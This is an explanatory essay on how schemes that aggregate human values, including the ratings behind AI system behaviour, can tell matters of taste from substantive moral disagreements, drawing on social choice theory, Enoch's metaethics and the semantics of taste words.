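# Matters of taste and moral disagreement: how to tell them apart when aggregating human values

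## What does it mean to set a disagreement aside as a matter of taste?

An aggregation scheme is any rule that takes many people's preferences or judgements and returns one decision, ranking or policy. Examples include elections, committee votes and the procedure a company uses to turn ratings from thousands of users into the behaviour of one AI system. The study of such rules, social choice theory, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form around 1950 with the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

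All these schemes have to handle both minor disagreements, about things like food, clothes and music, and serious ones, about cruelty, justice and when it is permissible to kill. It seems clear that a scheme should treat a disagreement over pizza differently from one over torture, but much less clear what separates the two kinds, or who gets to decide which kind a new disagreement is.

A *matter of taste* is a disagreement in which nobody has to be mistaken and nobody is entitled to have others share their attitude. A *substantive disagreement* is one that an aggregation scheme must settle on its merits, rather than by leaving it to each person or choosing a midpoint. To *set a disagreement aside* is to remove it from collective decision, either by leaving it to each person or by giving the attitude in question no weight.

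### Three disputes under one voting rule

Suppose a village association has a hundred members. They dine together once a month, hold a ceremony for their dead once a year, and own a barn that some members want to use for cockfights. They decide all three matters by simple majority, and each vote happens to split sixty to forty. Sixty want to dine at the grill and forty at the noodle house. Sixty want to require black at the ceremony, and forty want to wear white, the colour of mourning in their families. Sixty want the cockfights and forty want to forbid them.

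Nobody could object much to the grill on a single evening. After two years of it, the forty who prefer noodles have a grievance about fairness, since they make up two fifths of the company and have never had noodles. The result may also be wasteful. If each noodle-eater would gain two units of enjoyment from winning and each grill-eater only one, the noodle house would produce eighty units and the grill sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved more generally that when people's stakes differ, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

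The forty at the ceremony resent that the group voted on their clothes at all, when nothing about the event required everyone to match. Alternating the colours from year to year would not help, because everyone would then wear the wrong thing half the time.

The opponents of the cockfights have a different complaint. They hold that sixty people's enjoyment cannot justify what happens to the birds, which have no vote. They do not want a turn, and being allowed to stay at home does not satisfy them. If eleven supporters had changed sides, the ban would have passed, but the opponents would have got what they wanted for a reason they consider irrelevant.

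Any single rule that uses only the votes must give the same answer for the dinner, the ceremony and the barn, because the votes are identical. Majority rule, for example, counts each vote as +1 or −1 and takes the sign of the total, which is +20 in all three cases. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies four conditions. One of these is neutrality, which requires that reversing every vote reverse the decision, so that neither option has an advantage because of what it is. A designer can give up neutrality, as a jury does when it presumes innocence, and could likewise require a two-thirds majority for anything cruel. But someone would then have to decide which proposals are cruel, because the votes don't contain that information.

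The same distinction applies to disagreements that aren't about morality. Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* contrasts friends choosing a restaurant with doctors choosing between two treatments, exactly one of which will save the patient. Suppose three people vote two to one in each case. No friend's choice is more correct than another's, so the majority may as well prevail, but with the doctors it matters who is likely to be right. Suppose the two who agree are residents, each with a 70 percent chance of picking the right treatment, and the third is a specialist with an 85 percent chance. The rule most likely to save the patient weights each opinion by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the doctor's chance of being right. Each resident gets a weight of 0.85 and the specialist gets 1.73, slightly more than the residents combined, so the specialist's choice always prevails.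 This rule picks the right treatment 85 percent of the time, barely better than the 84.7 percent for a simple majority, but a resident who called it unfair would have misunderstood that the purpose of the vote was to save the patient.

### Four things a scheme can do

The association has four options when its members disagree. It can *leave* the matter to each person, so that members mourn in whatever colour they like. It can *split* the difference or take turns, such as by holding two of every five dinners at the noodle house. It can *decide* the matter by working out which answer is right and acting on it. Or it can *discount* one side's attitude, giving it no weight. For example, the sixty who voted for black were voting partly on what forty other people should wear. The association might disregard that wish as an external preference, a preference about other people's lives, and count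 only what each member wants to wear.

Leaving and discounting are the two ways of setting a disagreement aside. Splitting often suits the same disputes, but it doesn't set the disagreement aside, because the group still makes a decision and both sides' wishes still shape it. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, instead distinguishes three kinds of solution. Compromise solutions feed the disagreement into a fair procedure, epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence of the truth, and moral solutions apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore who thinks what. Epistemic and moral solutions are both ways of deciding on the merits. Robinson doesn't include leaving people to themselves, perhaps because the paper starts from an AI system that has to make a decision.

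Leaving the choice to each member is a modest option for the ceremony, because each side gets what it wants for itself. For the barn, it means adopting the policy the sixty voted for, which is that each member may attend or stay away. Discounting can be just as partisan, because if the association dismisses the forty's objection as squeamishness, the vote becomes sixty to nil.

Splitting also causes problems in moral disputes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a "checkerboard" law that permits abortion to women born on even days of the month and forbids it to women born on odd ones. Dworkin thought such a law would offend against the moral coherence of the legal system. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, gives the simpler explanation that no good reason supports the distinction. Arbitrary lines are fine where people need some line and it hardly matters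 which, as with the birth date that determines who may vote in the next election, but abortion and the cockfights are not such cases. Holding the cockfights on alternate Saturdays would spare half the birds, and the forty might think that better than nothing, but neither side would think it answered the moral question.

### Preferences, judgements, conventions and moral claims

A preference is wanting or liking one thing more than another. A judgement is a view about what is so, including which of two things is better. As Rabinowicz (2011) observes in *Democracy*, somebody may judge *b* the better option overall and still prefer *a*, perhaps because *a* is better for that person.

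What an aggregation scheme should return depends on whether the rankings express preferences or judgements. Suppose ten of the hundred members rank *a* above *b* and the other ninety rank them equal. If the rankings express preferences, *a* should win, since it pleases ten people and disappoints nobody. If they express judgements, the result should be a tie, since ninety people have found the options equally good. Rabinowicz considers a rule that picks the ranking with the smallest average distance from the members' own. If the distance between "*a* above *b*" and a tie is *k*, the average distance is 0.9*k* for "*a* above *b*" and 0.1*k* for the tie. The rule therefore picks the tie, which is right for judgements but wrong for preferences.

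People can disagree morally without any clash of preferences. In Robinson's examples, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, and neither can be mistaken about which is better because there is no fact about it. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity, but their desires may be exactly the same, since both may want the holiday equally and want to go only if going is permissible.

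Social convention lies between taste and morality. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* surveys, characterised conventions as local, alterable by the people in charge, and useful for coordination. Wearing black to a funeral is a reasonable example. On Turiel's account, moral rules also apply in other places and don't depend on what the authorities permit, and people defend them by pointing to harm, injustice or violated rights. Critics object that this last part doesn't hold across cultures, because many cultures moralise much more than that. For now, a moral claim can be defined more minimally as a claim about what people may or must do that the speaker takes to bind others whether or not they share the speaker's attitude.

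Economists sometimes use "taste" in another sense. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper behind much of the modern field, Arrow calls a person's ranking of social states by their own consumption their *tastes*, and the ranking they reach after adding their standards of equity their *values*. Arrow conceded that the distinction is "by no means clear cut". For example, someone may enjoy the sight of a neighbour's well-kept lawn much as they enjoy their own. In aggregation schemes, "a matter of taste" describes a disagreement, which people can have whether or not their motives are selfish.

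Whether a disagreement can be set aside as a matter of taste may seem to depend entirely on whether morality is objective. Moral objectivists hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) compare this to a computer screen, which would still be rectangular if everybody believed it was round. Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a culture or an individual; Pölzler and Wright liken the cultural version to social convention and the individual version to taste. Expressivists hold that moral sentences serve mainly to express attitudes, somewhat as "Hooray!" does. Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates disagreement in attitude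 with two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve conflicting beliefs as well, but that conflict in attitude is what makes them moral.

On that view, the disagreements over dinner and cockfights have the same basic form, but an expressivist can still treat them differently. The definition of a matter of taste has two parts, and a disagreement can meet one without the other. A relativist might grant that neither side is mistaken in either dispute (philosophers call such a disagreement faultless) and still insist that the opponents of cockfighting, unlike the noodle-eaters, have a claim on everyone else's conduct. An objectivist still has to say which disputes have an objective answer. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, affects how one describes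 the line between matters of taste and other disagreements but doesn't determine where it falls.

### Two errors

A scheme that treats a moral question as a matter of taste leaves whoever is wronged without protection. For example, if the association leaves cockfighting to each member's conscience, birds die in the fights. A scheme can also make the opposite mistake and impose one group's habits on everyone, as when the association declares white indecent at a funeral and forty people have to mourn in clothes that mean nothing to them.

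An association can easily avoid either error alone. It could avoid imposing habits on anyone by leaving everything to individuals, or avoid abandoning victims by deciding everything on its merits, provided it judged well. The two errors also tend to affect different people. People who have to wear the wrong colour can protest at the next meeting, but abandoned victims often had no vote. Members' complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common.

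The form of a preference does not reveal the error either. Arrow compared a landowner's dislike of factory smoke with the same person's extreme distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. Both are preferences about the state of the world, and their structure does not distinguish them. Arrow supposed that most Americans would count the dislike of smoke and ignore the distaste for heathenism, and that quite a few would do the opposite. He concluded that deciding which preferences are relevant "is itself a value judgment".

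### What a principled basis would need

A principled basis for the line between taste and justice should at least sort the clear cases correctly. If it classed torture as a matter of taste, or the choice between grill and noodles as a matter of justice, nobody would have reason to trust it on harder cases. But clear cases are somewhat rarer than they look. Mulligan reports evidence of fewer accidents when people drive on the left, so even the seemingly arbitrary choice of which side to drive on may have a right answer. Dinner stops being a matter of taste once a member of the group has a fatal allergy. The basis therefore has to sort disputes by what is at stake in them, because a fixed list of topics would misclassify disputes when the facts changed.

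A basis for sorting disagreements should also not assume the moral answer in advance. Calling cockfighting a substantive matter because it is wrong, for example, decides the dispute in the act of classifying it. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", as opposed to immoral and as opposed to non-moral, and sorting needs only the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Turiel's tradition sometimes confuse the two. After offering evidence that a judgement is moral and not merely conventional, they write as though they had shown it to be true. If Arrow is right that every choice about which preferences count is a value judgement, no basis will be free of values, but it is reasonable to demand that a basis not presuppose the answer to the dispute it is sorting.

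Finally, people who disagree must be able to use the same basis. When each side applies it honestly, they should mostly get the same classification, even if they disagree about cockfighting or about whether morality is objective. This is hard to achieve. In 1992 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt presented adults and children in Brazil and the United States with stories about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Students at elite universities judged the acts to be matters of convention or personal preference. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them to be wrong everywhere. If a designer relied on the students to list matters of taste, most of the other participants would reject the list.

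## Why would a conflict of taste call for different treatment from a moral conflict?

People who disagree about which questions are matters of taste may still agree about how to behave in a dispute. The philosopher David Enoch built an argument for moral objectivism on that possibility in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and the book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He argues that if moral claims only reflected people's preferences, a moral dispute would call for the same treatment as a dispute about how to spend the afternoon, and it doesn't. The designer of an aggregation scheme needs Enoch's premise that the two kinds of conflict deserve different responses, but doesn't have to settle whether morality is objective.

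### Enoch's argument

Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together. One wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis, but each would rather do either activity together than do anything alone. Enoch holds that they should flip a coin, take turns or find some other solution that favours neither. Insisting on the film would be wrong, because it would treat one friend's preference as more important merely because of whose it is. In an interview with Marshall, Enoch describes two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so perhaps they should order strawberry, which is both people's second choice.

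Enoch's general principle of Impartiality is that when a conflict between people comes from their mere preferences, feelings or attitudes, they should step back from these and accept an impartial, egalitarian solution. Manne and Sobel's *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* quotes the principle's last sentence: "Standing one's ground is, in such cases, morally wrong."

Factual disputes seem to be different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, illustrate this with two people defusing a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, while the other wants to cut the blue one, which would set the bomb off. The first person is permitted, and perhaps required, to insist on the red wire.

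Now suppose the two are planning a medical experiment on animals. One method spares the animals pain, and the other causes serious suffering but costs slightly less. One researcher objects to the suffering, and the other thinks it is morally irrelevant. Enoch expects most people to agree that the objector may stand firm, much as the person with the red wire may.

The handout *Robust realism* (2026), written for an ethics course, sets out the argument as a proof by contradiction. It starts from a deliberately crude view that Enoch calls caricaturized subjectivism. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

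1. Moral judgements report simple preferences, like a preference for tennis over a film.
2. If so, moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. Conflicts of preference call for an impartial solution.
4. Moral conflicts therefore call for an impartial solution.
5. But in some moral conflicts a party may stand firm.

Since the fourth and fifth steps contradict each other, Enoch rejects the first. He grants that nobody holds a view this crude, but he thinks the argument also works against expressivism and against more sophisticated theories on which moral truth depends on human responses.

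According to Manne and Sobel, Enoch accepts that Impartiality has exceptions, that it may even fail more often than it holds, and that he has no account of when it holds. He claims only that in many circumstances it holds for a conflict of preference while nothing similar holds for a factual or moral one. He also accepts that people in a factual dispute should often move towards each other's views if they are equally well justified. Someone may stand firm only if they are both right and better justified, and even then refusing to compromise may do too much practical harm.

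These concessions weaken the proof, because the fourth step follows only if Impartiality covers the kind of preference that moral judgements would be if subjectivism were true. As the handout points out, a subjectivist can reply that moral conflicts are among the exceptions to Impartiality. Enoch thinks this reply is ad hoc unless the subjectivist has some independent reason to treat moral preferences as special, and his critics have suggested several such reasons.

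### Is it the preference or the need to coordinate?

Manne and Sobel begin with conflicts of preference in which nobody seems to be under pressure to compromise. If you own two watches and want to keep both, and I have none and want both, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to mix in a little dog food. If I want more stars in the sky and you like the sky as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent to how many there are.

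Enoch gave them two possible answers. The first is that the pressure to compromise arises only when people need to coordinate. The second, which he later said was closer to his view, is that the pressure is always there but stronger considerations often hide it. Manne and Sobel see no evidence for the second answer, and the example of the stars does make it hard to believe. They find the first plausible, but on that answer the pressure seems to come from the need to coordinate rather than from the preference. The two friends want above all to be together, and whoever refuses to compromise puts that at risk.

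If that is right, a moral dispute should create the same pressure when the people in it need to coordinate. Manne and Sobel imagine two people who can save a child only by acting together. Both think that saving the child matters most, but they disagree about which kind of rescue would be slightly better morally, and they have tried and failed to argue it out. Surely they should flip a coin, even though their disagreement is moral.

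Some arithmetic makes the point more exact. Let a person's own favoured option be worth 1 by that person's lights, the other side's option *b*, and a failure to agree *d*. A coin flip is worth (1 + *b*)/2 on average. Standing firm, with a probability *q* that the other side gives way, is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*. Standing firm is therefore better only if *q* is greater than

((1 + *b*)/2 − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

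For the rescuers, *b* might be 0.98 and *d* zero, so standing firm makes sense only if the chance that the other person gives way is above 99 percent. For the friends, if the film-lover values tennis together at 0.8 and an afternoon alone at 0.2, the threshold is 87.5 percent. The researcher who objects to animal suffering might value the painful method at zero and no experiment at 0.6. A coin flip is then worth 0.5, less than no experiment, so this researcher should stand firm however stubborn the other is. The formula is the same whether the numbers measure enjoyment or moral value.

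Enoch could answer that this is a theory of bargaining and leaves out fairness. To remove the bargaining, he asks people to imagine that one party can dictate what the two will do, or that the other is too forgetful to hold a grudge. Then *q* is 1 and standing firm is always to that party's advantage, yet it still seems wrong to impose the film and right to impose the painless method. Manne and Sobel reply that these cases involve other wrongs, since it isn't nice to exploit a friend's bad memory, and people generally shouldn't control what others may permissibly do. On this view, dictating the film is wrong because playing tennis is permissible. That may well be true, but it is a moral judgement about the options, and anyone using a scheme that relied on it would already need to know which options are permissible.

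The need to coordinate helps decide whether to leave a matter to each person or split it. The hundred villagers want to dine together, so those who prefer noodles can ask for a share of the evenings. Mourners don't need to match, so the association can let everyone dress as they like. The association also needs a common policy for its barn, but that doesn't mean it should settle the conflict over cockfights by taking turns.

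Manne and Sobel suggest that people may generally hold out when it is particularly important that they get their way, whether or not the disagreement is moral. The importance can be personal or impersonal. They test this by changing the tennis case so that the friends are volunteering for the afternoon. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, and the other thinks it morally better to help an organisation that teaches tennis to troubled youths. The disagreement is now moral, but insisting on the film society seems as unreasonable as insisting on the film in the original case.

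In another pair of cases, Jack and Jill, a married couple, share their evening meals, and Jack wants to add shrimp to their vegetarian diet. In one case Jill finds shrimp disgusting, and in the other she likes it but thinks eating it is wrong. Manne and Sobel think Jill may refuse in both, because a veto over what one eats matters more than being able to eat everything one likes.

Enoch's counterexample involves a town whose only two doctors are both grieving and would prefer not to work. Time off is important to each of them, but they should still share the shifts. Manne and Sobel answer that the patients' need for a doctor is more important than either doctor's need for time off. If the two were hospital clowns, both might be allowed to stay home.

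The volunteers and the rescuers are good evidence that a moral disagreement needn't be a substantive one. But importance is harder to use as a replacement. The sixty villagers who want black at the ceremony may feel as strongly about it as the forty do about the birds. If personal importance is enough, both groups may stand firm. If only impersonal importance counts, the association has to work out what is impersonally important, which is much of what its members disagree about.

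### Is a moral judgement one more preference?

Expressivists have tried to explain the contrast without appealing to objective moral facts. In *On Standing One's Ground*, Sinclair (2014) compares moral attitudes to "serious negotiating concerns", which a person endorses on reflection, resists changing, considers very important and hopes others will come to share. An environmentalist's concern for wilderness is an example. Sinclair imagines two nations that both claim an islet in the river between them, and the islet is central to both national identities. Even if there is no fact about which nation has the better claim, neither has to accept a coin toss, and holding out may give them time to find a better solution.

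This explains why a person might be allowed to stand firm even if expressivism is true, but it allows both sides to do so. The researcher who prefers the painful method could also stand firm, given a deep enough commitment to cheap science. An aggregation scheme is always in the position of a third party who has to choose between the nations, and the fact that both may stand firm doesn't help with that choice.

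Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer a more useful explanation for a scheme that aggregates values. They suggest that someone who judges an action right already thinks it gives proper weight to what everyone affected wants and needs. A friend who insists on the film has not taken account of the other's wish to play tennis, whereas the researcher who objects to the painful method has a view about what to do after everyone's interests, including the other researcher's, have been given proper weight.

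In the village, an opponent of the cockfights may already have considered the sixty's enjoyment and the birds' suffering, and concluded that the fights should stop. If the association then counts this conclusion as one more unsatisfied wish, it mistakes a proposed answer for data. A supporter who has thought about the birds and finds the fights acceptable is also proposing an answer. The explanation shows why neither would consider a coin flip fair, though it doesn't show who is right. It doesn't require moral objectivism, since an expressivist or a relativist can say that moral attitudes exist partly to settle clashes between ordinary preferences.

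A simpler explanation is that moral conflicts often affect someone outside the dispute. In a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli imagines two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for the owner, and the other wants to torture it. A compromise between them would not be impartial, because it would ignore the dog's interest, which is far stronger than either of theirs. If that interest is counted, impartiality favours standing firm against the torture.

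Enoch replied to a similar suggestion that a desire to torture a dog is no reason at all to do so, whereas impartiality would make it a reason, though one outweighed by the dog's interests. Sepielli answers that everyone can matter without every preference mattering, and that an offensive taste might get no weight. That seems right about torture, but somebody has to decide which tastes are offensive, and Arrow's American, who has a distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, would willingly make that decision for other people.

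Subjectivists can also dispute what impartiality is. Perhaps it depends less on being willing to flip a coin than on what a person ultimately wants. Someone who wants people to be well off, regardless of who they are or of arbitrary features like skin colour, would be impartial even while refusing to compromise. The friend who insists on the film wants it for selfish reasons, but someone who stops a torturer usually doesn't act selfishly. This view removes the contradiction from Enoch's proof. However, the distinction it draws is between selfish and unselfish wishes. A villager might want everyone to wear black because it comforts mourners, whoever they are, and that wish is as impartial as the wish to let people choose.

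### Pooling evidence and dividing satisfaction

The mathematics of voting has a similar distinction between votes that are evidence about a fact, like those of the doctors choosing a treatment, and votes that only express what people want. This distinction doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about friends and dogs.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, treats votes as evidence about which of two answers is correct. It assumes that one of the answers is correct, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, that *p* is above one half but below 1, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority in an odd-numbered group of three or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with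 probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

If votes express only wants, we can ask how likely each member is to get what they want, but it makes no sense to ask how likely the majority is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Rae-Taylor theorem, which applies when each member is equally likely to want either option, and gains one unit of utility when the group chooses the one they want and nothing otherwise. Under these conditions, majority rule gives every member the highest expected utility. With three members whose wishes are independent, a member loses only when both of the others want the opposite, which happens a quarter of the time. If the group flipped a coin instead, each member would lose half the time.

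| Members | Chance that the majority is right, if each member is right 60% of the time | Chance that a given member gets their wish, if wishes are random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 75% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 54% |

The two columns move in opposite directions because each extra voter brings more evidence but leaves the others with less influence.

Losing a vote also means something different in a conflict of taste than in a moral conflict. Suppose a hundred people vote sixty to forty on a factual question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and each person is independently right 60 percent of the time. The odds in favour of the majority's answer are then (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so the forty should change their minds. The forty villagers who lose the vote on dinner, by contrast, have learned nothing about whether they like noodles.

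Enoch's claim that people may stand firm in factual disputes has a limit. Someone who disagrees with two colleagues, each right 60 percent of the time, should stand firm only if they are right more than 69 percent of the time themselves. Enoch's concession about equally justified people also supports this limit.

A conflict of taste raises the question of how to divide satisfaction, and more than one way of doing so can be called impartial. When two friends disagree, flipping a coin between the options is the same as drawing one friend's name from a hat. The two methods differ for a hundred villagers, of whom sixty prefer the grill and forty the noodle house. On average, a coin gives the noodle house half the evenings and drawing a name gives it 40 percent. Majority rule gives it none, although it also counts every vote equally. If each villager gains one unit from a favoured dinner, majority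 rule produces 60 units an evening, while drawing a name averages 52 and the coin 50. The Rae-Taylor theorem is not decisive for majority rule here, because it assumes that members' wishes vary at random, whereas the same forty people want noodles every month. Enoch's principle rules out simply insisting on the grill, but it leaves open which of these procedures to use.

A procedure designed for one kind of vote can work badly for the other. Drawing a name and letting that person decide is a reasonable way to choose a restaurant. If 101 people used it to answer a factual question, they would be right 60 percent of the time, instead of 98 percent with a majority vote, because they would ignore the evidence in the other 100 votes.

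If there are moral facts, as objectivists hold, a scheme for aggregating values could treat moral votes as evidence of them, but even a large majority can be unreliable. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If 101 independent voters are each right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Adding voters also helps less when their votes aren't independent. If 101 voters copy three independent newspapers, in blocs of 34, 34 and 33, and each newspaper is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time, the same as a majority of three independent voters.

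Moral views that people absorb from the same upbringing are likely to have both problems, and there is no answer key for measuring anyone's moral reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that even for ordinary facts, nobody can have evidence for competence and independence at the same time. The sixty votes for cockfighting are therefore weak evidence that it is permissible, far weaker than odds of 3,300 to 1 would suggest.

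### Using the argument to sort disagreements

Enoch's argument gives a designer a reason to care which kind of disagreement a scheme is facing, but it doesn't give the scheme a way to find the substantive disagreements by looking for those in which people may stand firm. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, observes that the argument relies on a substantive moral premise. An error theorist, who thinks that moral claims aim at objective truth and never achieve it, cannot accept that premise. A designer has a similar problem with the two researchers. People are confident that the objector may stand firm largely because they are confident that animal suffering matters, and the other researcher thinks it doesn't, so sorting the dispute this way would assume that the objector is right.

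One of Enoch's informal tests for objectivity, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, comes from a joke. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason not to eat spinach is that he dislikes it. But it isn't funny when someone says they are glad they didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. This suggests that people don't think the wrongness of slavery depends on their own attitudes.

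Anyone can try the test without a theory, but different people will get different results. A villager brought up to wear black to funerals might be glad of it, because otherwise they would wear white, and white is indecent. The forty would probably laugh, but many of the sixty would see nothing funny. Similarly, Enoch thinks that for many believers, religious claims pass all his tests, which shows only that believers intend the claims to be objective, not whether the claims are true. People can intend a custom the same way if they hold it firmly enough.

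Enoch also discusses critics who take widespread moral disagreement as evidence against objectivity. They would need a criterion for which disagreements undermine a subject's objectivity, and Enoch writes that he knows of no fully successful way to supply the details.

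## Does ordinary language mark the difference between taste and morality?

Enoch's spinach joke works because people recognize that the child's remark is absurd, even if they have never thought about objectivity. Philosophers of language and linguists have studied such reactions more systematically. If "this is tasty" and "this is wrong" are different kinds of remark, the difference might affect which sentences sound natural. Both sides of a moral dispute could then use the same test, since they speak the same language.

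### An argument about parsley

Stojanovic (2017), in *Context and disagreement*, describes two people in a restaurant. Kathy, who loves parsley, says "This is delicious", and Rob, who hates it, says "No, it isn't." Neither seems wrong in the way that someone who puts São Paulo north of Rio de Janeiro is wrong. But Rob has denied exactly what Kathy asserted, so they seem to disagree, and it seems that two people who really disagree can't both be right. The puzzle of *faultless disagreement* is that each of these claims is plausible alone, but they can't all be true.

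Contextualists hold that what "delicious" means depends on who is speaking. When Kathy says "Parsley is delicious" and Rob answers "No, it isn't", she means that it is delicious to her, he means that it isn't delicious to him, and both are right. But this makes Rob's "no" hard to explain, because if Kathy had said "I'm hungry", he could not have answered "No, I'm not." One contextualist, Dan López de Sa, replies that people who call a dish delicious usually presuppose that their companions share their taste, which is why the remark helps someone decide what to order. If Kathy and Rob do have similar tastes, they disagree and one of them is wrong. Otherwise, they are talking past each other.

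Relativists such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane hold that Kathy and Rob are discussing a single claim, whose truth depends on who is judging it. The claim that parsley is delicious is true by Kathy's taste and false by Rob's, so Kathy can be right to accept it and Rob can be right to reject it. Stojanovic objects that this doesn't explain the disagreement. If Kathy intends her claim to be judged by her taste, Rob intends his denial to be judged by his, and both know this, they have nothing to dispute. Similarly, a person who thinks "it's Tuesday" on a Tuesday doesn't disagree with someone who rejects that thought on a Wednesday.

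MacFarlane adds rules for making assertions, including one that requires speakers to retract an earlier claim if it is false by their present taste. Stojanovic cites experiments by Markus Kneer in which participants considered someone who used to like fish sticks and no longer does. Almost none thought this person had to retract the earlier statement that fish sticks are tasty.

A third account treats the dispute as what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. Kathy expresses a liking for parsley and Rob expresses a dislike of it, and they would disagree just as much if they said "I like it" and "I dislike it." The idea comes from expressivism, but a contextualist can adopt it too.

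Wyatt, in *How to Canberra-plan disagreement*, also locates taste disagreement in preferences. If you relish espresso and I find it oppressively bitter, we disagree about its flavour even if we never discuss it. The disagreement therefore consists in our states of mind, and the meaning of "delicious" may not explain it. Wyatt argues that our preferences are incompatible, which means, roughly, that one person could not hold both at once.

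### Setting aside whatever is faultless

These accounts suggest a simple rule for aggregation, which is to set aside exactly those disagreements that are faultless. A designer could use this rule without choosing between the accounts. Contextualists deny that Kathy and Rob strictly contradict each other, but on all three accounts neither has to be mistaken.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the same sentence can express different claims. In Stojanovic's example, Kathy might explain that she only meant parsley is delicious to her, and Rob might accept that. Or she might insist that it is delicious to anyone, in which case they disagree about a general claim, as they might about whether parsley contains more iron than cilantro. A cook planning dinner for the hundred villagers would need to know which she meant, because a claim about what people in general enjoy can be false.

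The rule also leaves out the need to coordinate. Rob can give Kathy his parsley, but the villagers want to eat together, so the association has to choose between the grill and the noodle house even though that disagreement is faultless too.

People in a disagreement may also be unable to recognise it as faultless. Wyatt quotes the philosopher Mark Richard's argument about two cheeses, Beaufort and Tome. If I think Beaufort is better, I also think it is true that Beaufort is better. If you think it isn't, I have to conclude that you believe something false and are therefore mistaken. Wyatt thinks the argument allows disagreements in belief to be faultless, but doesn't allow a person in one to recognise it as faultless while holding the belief.

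If disagreements of taste are conflicts of preference, as Wyatt thinks they probably are, Kathy and Rob can avoid this problem and agree that neither is mistaken. People with opposing moral beliefs can't, because someone who believes the cockfights are wrong has to think their supporters are mistaken. That person would reject a rule that first required everyone to call the dispute faultless. Psychologists have used questionnaires to study whether people do in fact think both sides of a moral dispute can be right.

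### Do moral words behave like taste words?

Stojanovic (2019), in *Disagreements about Taste vs. Disagreements about Moral Issues*, argues that philosophers increasingly and wrongly treat moral disagreements like disagreements of taste. Stojanovic holds that several linguistic criteria separate taste words from moral words, and that these differences affect the disagreements themselves. McNally and Stojanovic, in *Aesthetic Adjectives*, set out such tests in detail. They hold that words like "tasty" require an experiencer, someone who has the relevant experience, while words like "good" and "bad" convey a positive or negative evaluation that needn't come directly from experience.

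One sign that "tasty" involves an experiencer is that people don't normally call food tasty unless they have tried it. Someone who has only heard about shortbread can say "Apparently, shortbread is tasty" but not "Shortbread is tasty." By contrast, people can say that torture is wrong without having witnessed it. Soria-Ruiz, in *Expressive inferences & mighty obstacles*, does discuss Malte Willer and Christopher Kennedy's observation, though, that a moral judgement normally implies that the speaker has a practical stance towards what they are judging.

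Adding "to me" is a poor way to tell taste from morality. "The situation was shocking to us" is fine, but McNally and Stojanovic mark even "The cake was delicious to me" as odd. They prefer a test with "looks" and "sounds". "The cake looks delicious to me" strongly suggests that the speaker would like to eat it, whereas "His behavior looks good to me" sounds strange without a special context.

McNally and Stojanovic also compare "find" with "consider". "I consider lying bad" is an ordinary moral remark, while "I find lying bad" suggests that the speaker has tried lying and is describing the experience. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, they found 2,353 uses of an adjective in this construction with "find". Only nine of these used "good", "better" or "best", and none used "bad". Those counts are low for such common words, but the most frequent adjectives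 included "difficult", "useful" and "necessary", which are not really words for matters of taste.

*The presumption of Realism* uses the same verb to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. Karl can find a tripe dish tasty, but it makes no sense to say that he finds it vegetarian, because whether it contains meat is a matter of fact. Moral words seem subjective by this test, since "Karl finds it wrong to eat meat" sounds natural. The phrase "in my opinion" gives a similar result. "In my opinion, Lionel Messi is 170 cm tall" sounds odd, but "In my opinion, eating meat is morally wrong" does not.

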